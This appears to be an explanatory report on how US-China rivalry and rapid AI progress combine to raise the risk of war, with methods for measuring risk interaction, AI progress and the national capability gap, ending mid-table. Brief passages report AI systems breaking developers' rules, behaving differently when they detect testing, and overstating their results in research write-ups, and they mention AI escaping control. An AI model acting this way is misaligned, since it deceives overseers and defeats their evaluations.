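# US-China rivalry and rapid AI progress: judging the combined risk and preparing for it

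## The two trends and the terms used to discuss them

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two leading AI industries, and relations between them have worsened since the mid-2010s. In the same period, AI has grown from a research field into a technology that both governments treat as a source of national power. Security scholars now study how these two trends affect each other. A country that fears losing a race may take less care over the AI it builds, and a sudden new AI capability could frighten a nuclear-armed state into rash action.

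### The rivalry in outline

Much of the public record comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. That mandate leads it to look for threats, and its tone towards Beijing is hostile, but most of the events it lists are matters of record.

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, as Chinese territory, and most scenarios of a war between the two powers begin there. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) records large Chinese exercises around the island that included the China Coast Guard for the first time. A coast guard can stop and inspect merchant ships without anyone declaring war. Two years later the commission warned that China was building the means to blockade or quarantine Taiwan without a full invasion, and that its armed forces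 were working towards a readiness milestone in 2027, according to a summary in 張's *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓「恐擾亂全球半導體供應」* (2026). The commission also thinks that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years, according to 沈's *美國會報告示警！北京把九合一當「試金石」若失算恐升級封鎖台灣* (2026). American policy has become harder to read. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes how a run of high-level meetings unsettled it, including the May summit of Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. The two leaders met again in Washington in September (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, September 25, 2026*, 2026).

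China's nuclear force is growing. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The American stockpile is still several times larger. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first full-range test of that type. From waters near China, the missile can reach Alaska, Guam and Hawaii but not the continental United States, though the Pentagon estimates that a longer-range missile has already replaced it on deployed submarines. China's conventional forces are growing too. *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) notes that the Pentagon called the buildup "historic" in its annual report. *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (CBS News) reports that a Washington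 consultancy has found that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does.

USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) sets out the American complaint about trade, which is that Beijing subsidises its manufacturers, floods foreign markets with goods they cannot sell at home and uses other countries' dependence on its supply chains as a weapon. In AI, Washington's main instrument against China is export controls. Developers train advanced AI on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts the sale of the best ones to China.

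The restrictions are being evaded. A committee of the House of Representatives has accused China of evading them through smuggling networks and industrial-scale fraud (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*). The US government has also loosened the rules several times, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

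Chips also tie the AI contest to the oldest of these disputes, the one over Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* concludes that a war in the strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. A blockade that Beijing began over sovereignty would therefore harm American AI as well, even if Beijing did not intend it to.

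### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The leading AI systems work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system plans the work, writes and runs software, checks the result and tries again. These systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They can out-argue expert human persuaders. They also write much of the code that laboratories use to build the next generation of AI. Rendall and colleagues regard this as arguably the early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The systems' reliability lags behind their skill. Some knowingly break their developers' rules. The most advanced can often tell when a developer is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. American companies make the strongest models, and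 the best Chinese models are some months behind.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single system that could draft a merger contract, diagnose a rare disease and design a circuit, each as well as a good professional, would qualify. The USCC's definition is much more demanding and not quite consistent. The commission says AGI would be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which could mean parity, but also that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. When a writer claims that AGI is near or already here, it helps to check which definition they are using.

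The second half of the commission's definition comes close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. An example would be a system that redesigned a country's air defences by methods its best engineers could not follow. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Nobody has built one. Since September 2026, the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an American official who speaks of a "super intelligence dialogue" may have ordinary chatbots in mind.

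Superintelligence matters to strategists mainly because it might confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. If one state's AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run an impenetrable missile defence, its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Such an advantage would be hard to gain. The United States could not dictate terms to Moscow even when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. In *Promethean Rivalry*, which compares the AI contest with the nuclear and space races, Drexel stresses how short-lived the American advantage was. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear-armed state.

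Fear of such an advantage can do harm even if the advantage is unattainable. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. If Washington funded a crash programme for AGI because it feared a Chinese one, Beijing would have good reason to start the programme that Washington feared. The commitment problem makes this hard to resolve through diplomacy, because a state cannot make a believable promise not to exploit power it will gain later. A government on the verge of superintelligence could sincerely promise to share the benefits and coerce nobody, but nothing would hold it or its successor to the promise once it had the power to break it. Some writers hope that AGI might eventually help states to bind themselves, but that would be of little help to a rival that has to decide before then.

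A state that cannot trust such a promise may consider attacking while it still can. An attack is preventive if the attacker acts now because it expects to be weaker later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to strike, but the Israeli government feared it might build one. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Sabotaging a data centre to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence would normally be preventive. The distinction affects both the legality of the sabotage and how much time the attacker has to think.

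Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. For example, a Chinese coast guard cutter might collide with a freighter during an inspection off Taiwan, and an American destroyer might come to the freighter's help. Each navy might then call in aircraft to protect its ships, even though neither government wanted a battle. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or rushing to arm. The standard example of something that supports it is missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, because they could retaliate after any first strike. A technology that could find these submarines would weaken strategic stability.

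### How the two trends came to be discussed together

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the pairing an influential early statement in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes the rivalry and the rapid development of AI as two "tectonic trends" that appear to be "on a collision course". The phrase "strategic stability" had too many competing definitions for its purposes, so CNAS wrote instead of "strategic risks", meaning increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. It then set out five pathways by which military AI could raise them:

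- many separate improvements that add up to a Chinese military edge;
- effects on decision-making and on the information that leaders receive;
- uncrewed autonomous weapons and vehicles;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- command, control and communications.

These are causal arguments rather than measurements, and none of them depends on AGI. CNAS was considering better drones, sensors and planning software used by two wary militaries. It therefore recommended constraining China's military AI, but narrowly enough to avoid self-defeating steps, while building up American capabilities and negotiating with Beijing on confidence-building and crisis management.

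Sixteen months later, on November 19, 2024, the USCC sent Congress its 2024 report, which all twelve members had approved. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To support the program, the executive branch would receive authority and funding for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American defence procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

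The commission left most of the design open. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, and that the executive branch could work out the contracts. Critics attacked the premise. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission's own later work gives this criticism some support. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a Chinese strategy built on freely available models and factory data, which could yield lasting advantages even without the most advanced chips. That strategy makes China a serious competitor, but it is hardly a race to AGI. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*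 (2026) concerns China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from the silicon to the finished model ("from Wafer to Weights").

CNAS had treated the combination of the two trends as a hazard to manage, while the commission saw AI progress as the way to win the rivalry. RAND, the American research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, has since built a standing programme around the questions both had raised. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* aims to help decision makers prepare for what AGI may do to national security and world politics. The center funds its research from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts, and has run hundreds of "Day After" games, simulations in which officials, executives and academics work through a disruption caused by advanced AI. RAND has not required a single view. In a collection of essays it published in 2025,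 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that unbridled competition invites disaster, and Fearon argues that the nuclear revolution is not so easily dismissed.

### The main positions

Rendall and colleagues are among those who see the combination as the chief danger. They argue that a country could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that it could end with nobody in control of the winning AI. Sceptics about speed reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and military practice before they shift a balance of power, which gives governments time to adapt. Sceptics about the race itself say that China is not racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection,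 contends that faster progress could aid stability by shortening the uncertain period. Drexel also wants the United States to press ahead and extend its lead as far as it can, on the grounds that near-equal capabilities would be hazardous with a China that will not cooperate.

These positions are less opposed than they look. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they count this as a reason for urgency, because talk of a race could push Beijing into one. Much of the remaining disagreement is over matters that evidence can narrow, such as how fast AI is improving and what each government is doing about it. A person who has to judge the question, or prepare a government for it, needs to take these steps roughly in order, since the later ones use the answers to the earlier:

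1. State exactly what it would mean for the combination to be worse than its parts, so that evidence could count against the claim.
2. Measure how fast AI is advancing and how far apart the two countries are.
3. Estimate whether rivalry makes developers and governments less careful, and by how much.
4. Estimate the chance that one state attacks to stop the other from gaining a decisive lead.
5. Trace the ways in which AI could turn a crisis, over Taiwan or anything else, into a larger war.
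6. Choose a strategy that still makes sense if some of those estimates are wrong.
7. Plan for capabilities that do not exist yet, and rehearse the plans with the people who would have to carry them out.
8. Check what Washington and Beijing actually have ready, including agreements, staff and working channels of communication.

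## How to state the claim that the combination is worse

Two causes of harm are nearly always worse together than either is alone, so it is hardly worth disputing that this is true of rivalry and rapid AI progress. The stronger claim is that the combined danger exceeds the sum of the separate dangers. Testing that claim requires four estimates: the risk with both trends, with each one alone, and with neither.

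The claim also needs a single outcome and a time period. Rendall and colleagues' three dangers (losing the race, a war, losing control of AI) are different outcomes, and an American defeat in the race would be a gain for Beijing. An analyst could choose, say, a war between the United States and China before 2040 that kills more than a million people, and use that outcome throughout.

### Rivalry as a risk factor

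In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord developed a useful way to measure the size of indirect dangers. He defines an existential risk as something that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as a large asteroid. A risk factor raises the probability of such a catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also describes the opposite, a security factor, which lowers that probability.

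Ord estimates the size of a risk factor by imagining it removed from the coming century and asking how far the total risk would fall. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord guessed that removing war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk, because governments would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord put the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is about one in sixty, far more than Ord's figure for asteroids. These are one person's rough judgements from 2020, but the method allows wars and asteroids to be compared in the same units.

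Ord's figure of a tenth covers every route from war to catastrophe, including engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, so it does not isolate how war affects the danger from AI. The figures for several risk factors also can't be added together, because they overlap. Once one factor has been removed, removing another reduces the risk by less than it would have alone.

### The measure of interaction

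Epidemiologists have a standard way to separate out the joint part, which VanderWeele and Knol (2018), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain with figures on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Interaction is the part of the combined risk that is left after adding the separate increases to the baseline:

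*interaction = risk with both − risk with the first alone − risk with the second alone + risk with neither*

The last step adds the baseline back because each single risk includes it, so subtracting both risks removes it twice. For lung cancer, the result is 2.99 percentage points, about two-thirds of the risk to smokers exposed to asbestos.

The same calculation works for rivalry and AI. This table uses invented percentages for the chance of the war defined above.

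| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rivalry | 1% | 4% |
| Intense rivalry | 3% | 12% |

Rivalry alone adds 2 percentage points to the 1% baseline risk and rapid AI progress alone adds 3, so the risk with both would be 6% if their effects were additive. The risk with both is 12%. The other 6 points, half of the total, are due to the interaction between them.

On the ratio scale, however, there is no interaction: rivalry alone triples the baseline risk, rapid AI alone quadruples it, and the two together multiply it by exactly twelve. VanderWeele and Knol show that if both causes have any effect, and there is no interaction on one scale, there must be interaction on the other. The interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on the other. Smoking and asbestos together multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 41, which is more than adding their separate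 effects would give but less than the 53 or so that multiplying their separate ratios would give. Saying that two trends "interact" without naming the scale therefore means little more than that both of them matter.

A planner should use addition, because they need to know how many points of risk a given effort would remove. In the invented table, easing the rivalry cuts the risk to a third whether AI is slow or rapid, but that removes 2 points with slow AI and 8 with rapid AI. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a drug in short supply. The drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in two groups of patients, yet a hundred doses cure three extra people in one group and six in the other, because the second group starts from a higher chance of recovery. They still recommend reporting both scales, since ratios can offer clues about how the causes work.

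The table also shows why Ord's buttons overlap. Starting from 12%, removing the rivalry lowers the risk by 8 points and removing rapid AI lowers it by 9. These add up to 17 points, more than the entire risk, because both include the 6 points of interaction. A diplomat and an AI regulator could each truthfully take credit for those 6 points, so a budget that added their claims together would count them twice.

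Rivalry varies by degree, so "mild" and "intense" need definitions too. "Mild" might mean US-China relations in 2015, and "intense" might mean relations in 2026. The choice matters because the size of an interaction, and even its sign, can depend on which levels the analyst compares.

### Each trend strengthens the other

An interaction of 6 points could arise in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is mutual reinforcement, in which rivalry makes AI development faster or less careful while AI makes the rivalry more bitter. Rendall and colleagues describe both effects. A race encourages states to automate their armed forces and relax regulation. In the other direction, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead, and both may go into a war expecting to win.

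Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, make a related argument that enjoying the benefits of AI has two prerequisites: arrangements that let people keep meaningful agency alongside it, and a global security order stable enough for anyone to build those arrangements. The need for both does not imply that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Either failure is enough to prevent success, but some futures would fail on both counts. Adding the two risks counts those futures twice, so the overlap pulls the combined risk slightly below the sum. The dependence between the two prerequisites pushes the combined risk up, since an unstable world makes the arrangements for living with AI harder to build.

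If US-China rivalry and AI progress reinforce each other, safety practices at AI companies should change with the state of US-China relations, and relations should respond to advances in AI. It would count against the claim if companies kept the same pace whether relations improved or worsened, because they were responding to commercial competitors. It would also count against it if relations changed with tariffs and Taiwan, regardless of what AI companies released. Relations were already worsening years before ChatGPT, so at least part of the rivalry was not caused by the recent AI boom. Influence in only one direction would still matter to a planner, but it would not create a spiral.

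### Harm only when both pass a threshold

Some harms may require both rivalry and rapid AI progress. The US would not consider bombing a British data centre, however good British AI became, and it would have little reason to attack a hostile country with mediocre AI. A preventive attack becomes thinkable when a state deeply distrusts a rival that is about to take the lead. Formal models of bargaining before a war produce a similar threshold. Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The threshold would then depend on what each side could see of the other's progress, as well as on what the other had built.

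VanderWeele and Knol give a numerical test. If the risk with both causes is greater than the other three risks added together, there must be some cases in which the harm occurs when both causes are present and not otherwise. In the invented table, 12% exceeds 3% + 4% + 1% by 4 points, so at least 4 of the 12 points come from wars that would occur only with both trends.

A weaker test, which requires only some positive interaction, is enough if neither cause ever prevents the harm. That assumption is safe for smoking and lung cancer, but not for alcohol and strokes, because drinking may protect some people. AI might likewise prevent some wars, so the stricter test is the right one here.

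Even the strict test has limits. A failure leaves the question open. The test also assumes that the four numbers reflect real causes, which we can't confirm by observation because only one version of the 2030s will happen. When the numbers are a forecaster's estimates, the test shows only what those estimates commit the forecaster to believing.

Passing the test also doesn't show that there is a sharp threshold or that either trend influences the other. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a disease that develops in two stages. One exposure makes the first stage likelier and another makes the second stage likelier. Neither changes what the other does, yet their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The invented table could have arisen in the same way. Suppose that a grave crisis has a 10% chance of occurring and a 10% chance of becoming a war if it does, for a baseline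 risk of 1%. Rivalry raises the chance of a crisis to 30%. Rapid AI raises the chance that a crisis becomes a war to 40%, perhaps by leaving leaders less time to think. Together they produce the 12% in the table, though AI has not worsened the rivalry and the rivalry has not made AI less safe. A government in that position could work on either step, by preventing crises or by slowing them down, without having to break a spiral between the two trends.

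One clear case of the harm with just one of the causes present would refute the claim that it occurs only when both are present. A steady rise in dangerous incidents as AI improved would suggest that the risk grows gradually rather than jumping at a threshold. So would a long period in which one state held an obvious and growing lead while its bitter rival did nothing. The absence of any such attack so far is weak evidence, because we would expect it whether there is a threshold that nobody has reached or no threshold at all.

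### Both draw on the same attention

Even if neither trend affects the other directly, the two might also be worse together because of simultaneity, which means that the same decision makers must deal with both in the same period and have less time and capacity for each. For example, a president handling a blockade of Taiwan has fewer hours for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

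Researchers who study "polycrises" use the term only for global crises that are causally linked, not for crises that merely coincide. One link they describe is the diversion of attention and money, as when a security crisis draws both away from climate policy. They also distinguish slow-moving stresses from the sudden events that turn those stresses into crises.

That distinction applies well here and corrects a common imprecision. The rivalry and AI progress are stresses that have coexisted for years, so their coexistence alone cannot be the problem. The claim has to be about either the crises they set off or their steady drain on institutions. Other parts of the research apply less well. It deals with worldwide systems such as food, energy and finance, and it offers a way to map the connections between them more than a way to measure how much harm those connections add. The bottleneck in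 Washington and Beijing is much smaller, perhaps a few hundred people, which should make it easier to study.

Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two disasters striking together. If two independent events each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both happening is one in ten thousand. The same arithmetic applies to how often officials would have to handle two crises at once. Suppose that a Taiwan crisis and a serious AI incident each fill one week in ten (these figures are also invented). If the two are unrelated, they coincide in one week in a hundred, or about once every two years. If half of the weeks with a Taiwan crisis also bring an AI incident, they coincide five times as often. Such a link is plausible, because a blockade would interrupt the supply of chips and might come with AI-assisted cyberattacks, but anyone who relies on it has to argue for it.

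Years of argument over tariffs and export licences could raise the risk from AI if they used up the time and goodwill that AI agreements require, even if no US-China crisis coincided with one in AI. Ord suggests that climate change could have a similar effect, since even a middling degree of it might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from AI this century at 10%, so a rise of a tenth would add one percentage point. By comparison, multiplying Ord's 0.01% risk from natural pandemics by ten would add less than a tenth of a point.

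Simultaneity may be the easiest of these claims to test. A government could randomly assign groups of officials to a simulated Taiwan crisis, an AI incident, both or a routine day, and compare their decisions. If the groups with both problems did no worse than the separate results predict, the claim would be much weaker. Records showing that officials made real decisions no more slowly in busy weeks would also count against it. Where the claim holds, part of the remedy is cheap, since a government can hire more staff and give them separate tasks, but the president's time would still be limited.

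### Where the reasoning usually goes wrong

Risk estimates can easily count the same war more than once. A risk register might list a war over Taiwan at 3%, a war set off by AI at 4%, and "AI and Taiwan combined" on a third line. If fear of losing access to chips helped to start a war over Taiwan, that war would belong on all three lines. Listing each possible war once, before considering its causes, avoids this problem.

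Treating a correlation as an interaction is harder to spot. Some well-known maps of global risks join two dangers with a line because survey respondents expect them to appear together, which does not show that one affects the other. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a housing programme offered at random to homeless adults, and suppose that it helps people with jobs more than people without. Employment might just be a sign of better mental health, and then finding jobs for the others would not make the housing work better for them. Similarly, if AI accidents proved more common in years when US-China relations were poor, the reason might be that both governments had become more secretive. A summit that improved the mood but left the secrecy in place would then do little for AI safety.

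Wiblin suspects people are also drawn to stories in which several things go wrong, because each added detail makes the story more vivid, though less likely. Ord thinks this could well be right but is wary of winning arguments by diagnosing the other side's biases.

The most serious omission is usually dampening, where one trend reduces the harm from the other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might calm a rivalry by helping to monitor arms control agreements, easing conflicts over scarce resources through economic growth and giving leaders advice less distorted by emotion. Rivalry can also restrain AI, for example when export controls slow a competitor or fear of attack leads a state to invest in better defences. A single cause can also lower one risk while raising another. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely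 to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

Sometimes a factor lowers a risk in one setting and raises it in another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a breast cancer trial in which most patients did better with the drug tamoxifen, but women under 50 with low levels of a certain hormone receptor did better without it. AI might likewise make war less likely between states that use it to verify agreements and more likely between states that use it to search for each other's submarines. Suppose that rapid AI progress lowered the risk of war from 1% to 0.5% under mild rivalry but raised it from 3% to 5% under intense rivalry. The formula would give an interaction of 2.5 percentage points. Slowing AI would reduce the risk of war under intense rivalry but increase it under mild rivalry. Easing the rivalry would reduce the risk whether or not AI was advancing fast,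 and would reduce it more if it was.

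## How to measure the pace of AI and the gap between the two countries

The earlier table compared "slow" and "rapid" AI progress without giving numbers for either. AI is hard to measure directly, so a planner has to rely on indirect measures. Some choices about how to construct them can shift the result by several months.

### Composite indices

A single test soon stops being useful for comparing new AI models, because they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

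Epoch AI then fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record at release. Ordinary language models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024, and the record has risen by 14 points a year since then. As of September 1, 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June.

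Progress on this scale has therefore more than doubled in speed once, with no sign yet of a second acceleration. By mid-August 2026 the trend line had reached 164.5. No model had scored that high, but the shortfall was within the normal scatter. If the trend has held since, the record in early December should be near 169. The index measures only what tests can score, and developers can inflate it by training their models for the tests.

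### The length of task that agents complete

The length of the tasks AI can complete is an easier measure to picture. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then works out how long a task can get before the agents' success rate falls below a chosen level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's finding that this length doubles about every seven months. At an 80% success rate, it rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025, or a doubling about every five months. At a 50% success rate, the length in February 2025 was already close to an hour.

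More recently, in July 2026, the British and American governments' testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Of the two most capable models, one completed it in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. This was a single exercise on a network with no defenders, but it suggests that the growth has not slowed.

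### The speed-up of AI research

The most important measure for strategy is how much AI speeds up AI research, since that could change the pace of everything else. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (November 30, 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of that research. The institute thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up on the way there.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a sequel on November 18, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only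 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Models did much worse in Epoch AI's October 2026 study, because the task was harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique.

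These findings are compatible. OpenAI counted tasks that were already defined, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea, although it used only one idea as its yardstick. A laboratory needs both kinds of work, and the slower kind limits overall progress. If agents made four-fifths of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), on a July 2025 workshop, records that experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated.

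If automated research were already greatly speeding up AI progress, new models should score well above Epoch AI's trend line on the index, but by August 2026 they had not. This is only weakly reassuring, because much of the improvement in OpenAI's agents came during 2026 and may not show up in scores until the 2027 models.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The capability gap is how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. Using this method and data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

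The US government's estimate is similar. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on May 1 that it was about eight months behind. CAISI borrows its method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The chance *p* that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

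DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, including some that developers could not see. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on three mathematics contests they were within three points. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI's index gives a similar result, placing V4 just below GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

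However, V4 may not have been China's best model even in April. The table gives two lags, based on Epoch AI's scores, for each of three Chinese models released in 2026. One is measured from the first American model to reach the same score, and the other from the date when the trend line passed that score.

| Chinese model | Score | First American model to match it | Lag behind that model | Lag behind the trend line |
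|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April 20) | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 24) | 149.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 16) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

Kimi K2.6 and V4 differ by less than two points, within the margin of error, yet the first method puts them more than three months apart. This happens because American scores rise in jumps, and a model that falls just short of one jump is compared with the release before it. Measuring against the trend line gives a steadier and usually longer lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed by four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months.

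Kimi K3 narrowed the gap under either method. Its lag behind the trend line could be anywhere from three to seven months because of the uncertainty in its score alone.

K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also shows how much the gap depends on the skill being measured. It beat the best American models at designing web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after its release. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published tests of K3's ability to attack computers. It took full control of the target program in none of 41 cases, while the leading models did so in 20. It completed the 20-hour network attack in one attempt out of ten. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI had earlier found open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

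The gap between the two countries is more usefully measured in months than in percentages. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. Business Today (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. Yet in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. A small percentage gap and a long lag can both be right. When two models score 96% and 99% on an easy test, the three-point gap is close to the largest the test can show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about how reliable such tests are.

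### Computing power, export controls and copying

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. These shares are now old, and they are rough because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad.

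Individual models show the same imbalance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as many calculations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and that xAI's Grok 4 took more than 100 times as many. The figures for the American models are speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, four months after Grok 4, and scored within a point of it on the current index, so Chinese developers have clearly learned to do a lot with few chips.

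That complicates the case for export controls, which should widen the gap because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train for less time and serve fewer customers. The effect is delayed because new models are trained on chips that developers bought a year or more earlier, and smuggling and the looser American rules weaken the controls. Scarcity also changes what companies build. DW (2026) describes how the curbs led Chinese firms to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. A stable lag of seven months is weak evidence about whether the controls worked, because the gap might have been smaller without them and we can't observe what China would have done with unlimited chips.

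In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch. After Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder argues that K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. Distillation could explain those results because American models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about them. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking than into web design, so the results can't settle whether the accusation is true.

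If distillation matters a great deal, the gap should have a minimum size, because a company cannot copy a model until it can use it. American companies could increase that minimum by detecting bulk queries or by keeping their best models private. Keeping them private would also make the gap harder to measure, since nearly all public comparisons use released models.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

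A lag in months measures time, while a general or a hacker cares about capability. The two are linked by the rate of progress:

*gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years*

Take Epoch AI's average lag of seven months and keep it fixed.

| Rate of progress | Gap | A step of similar size |
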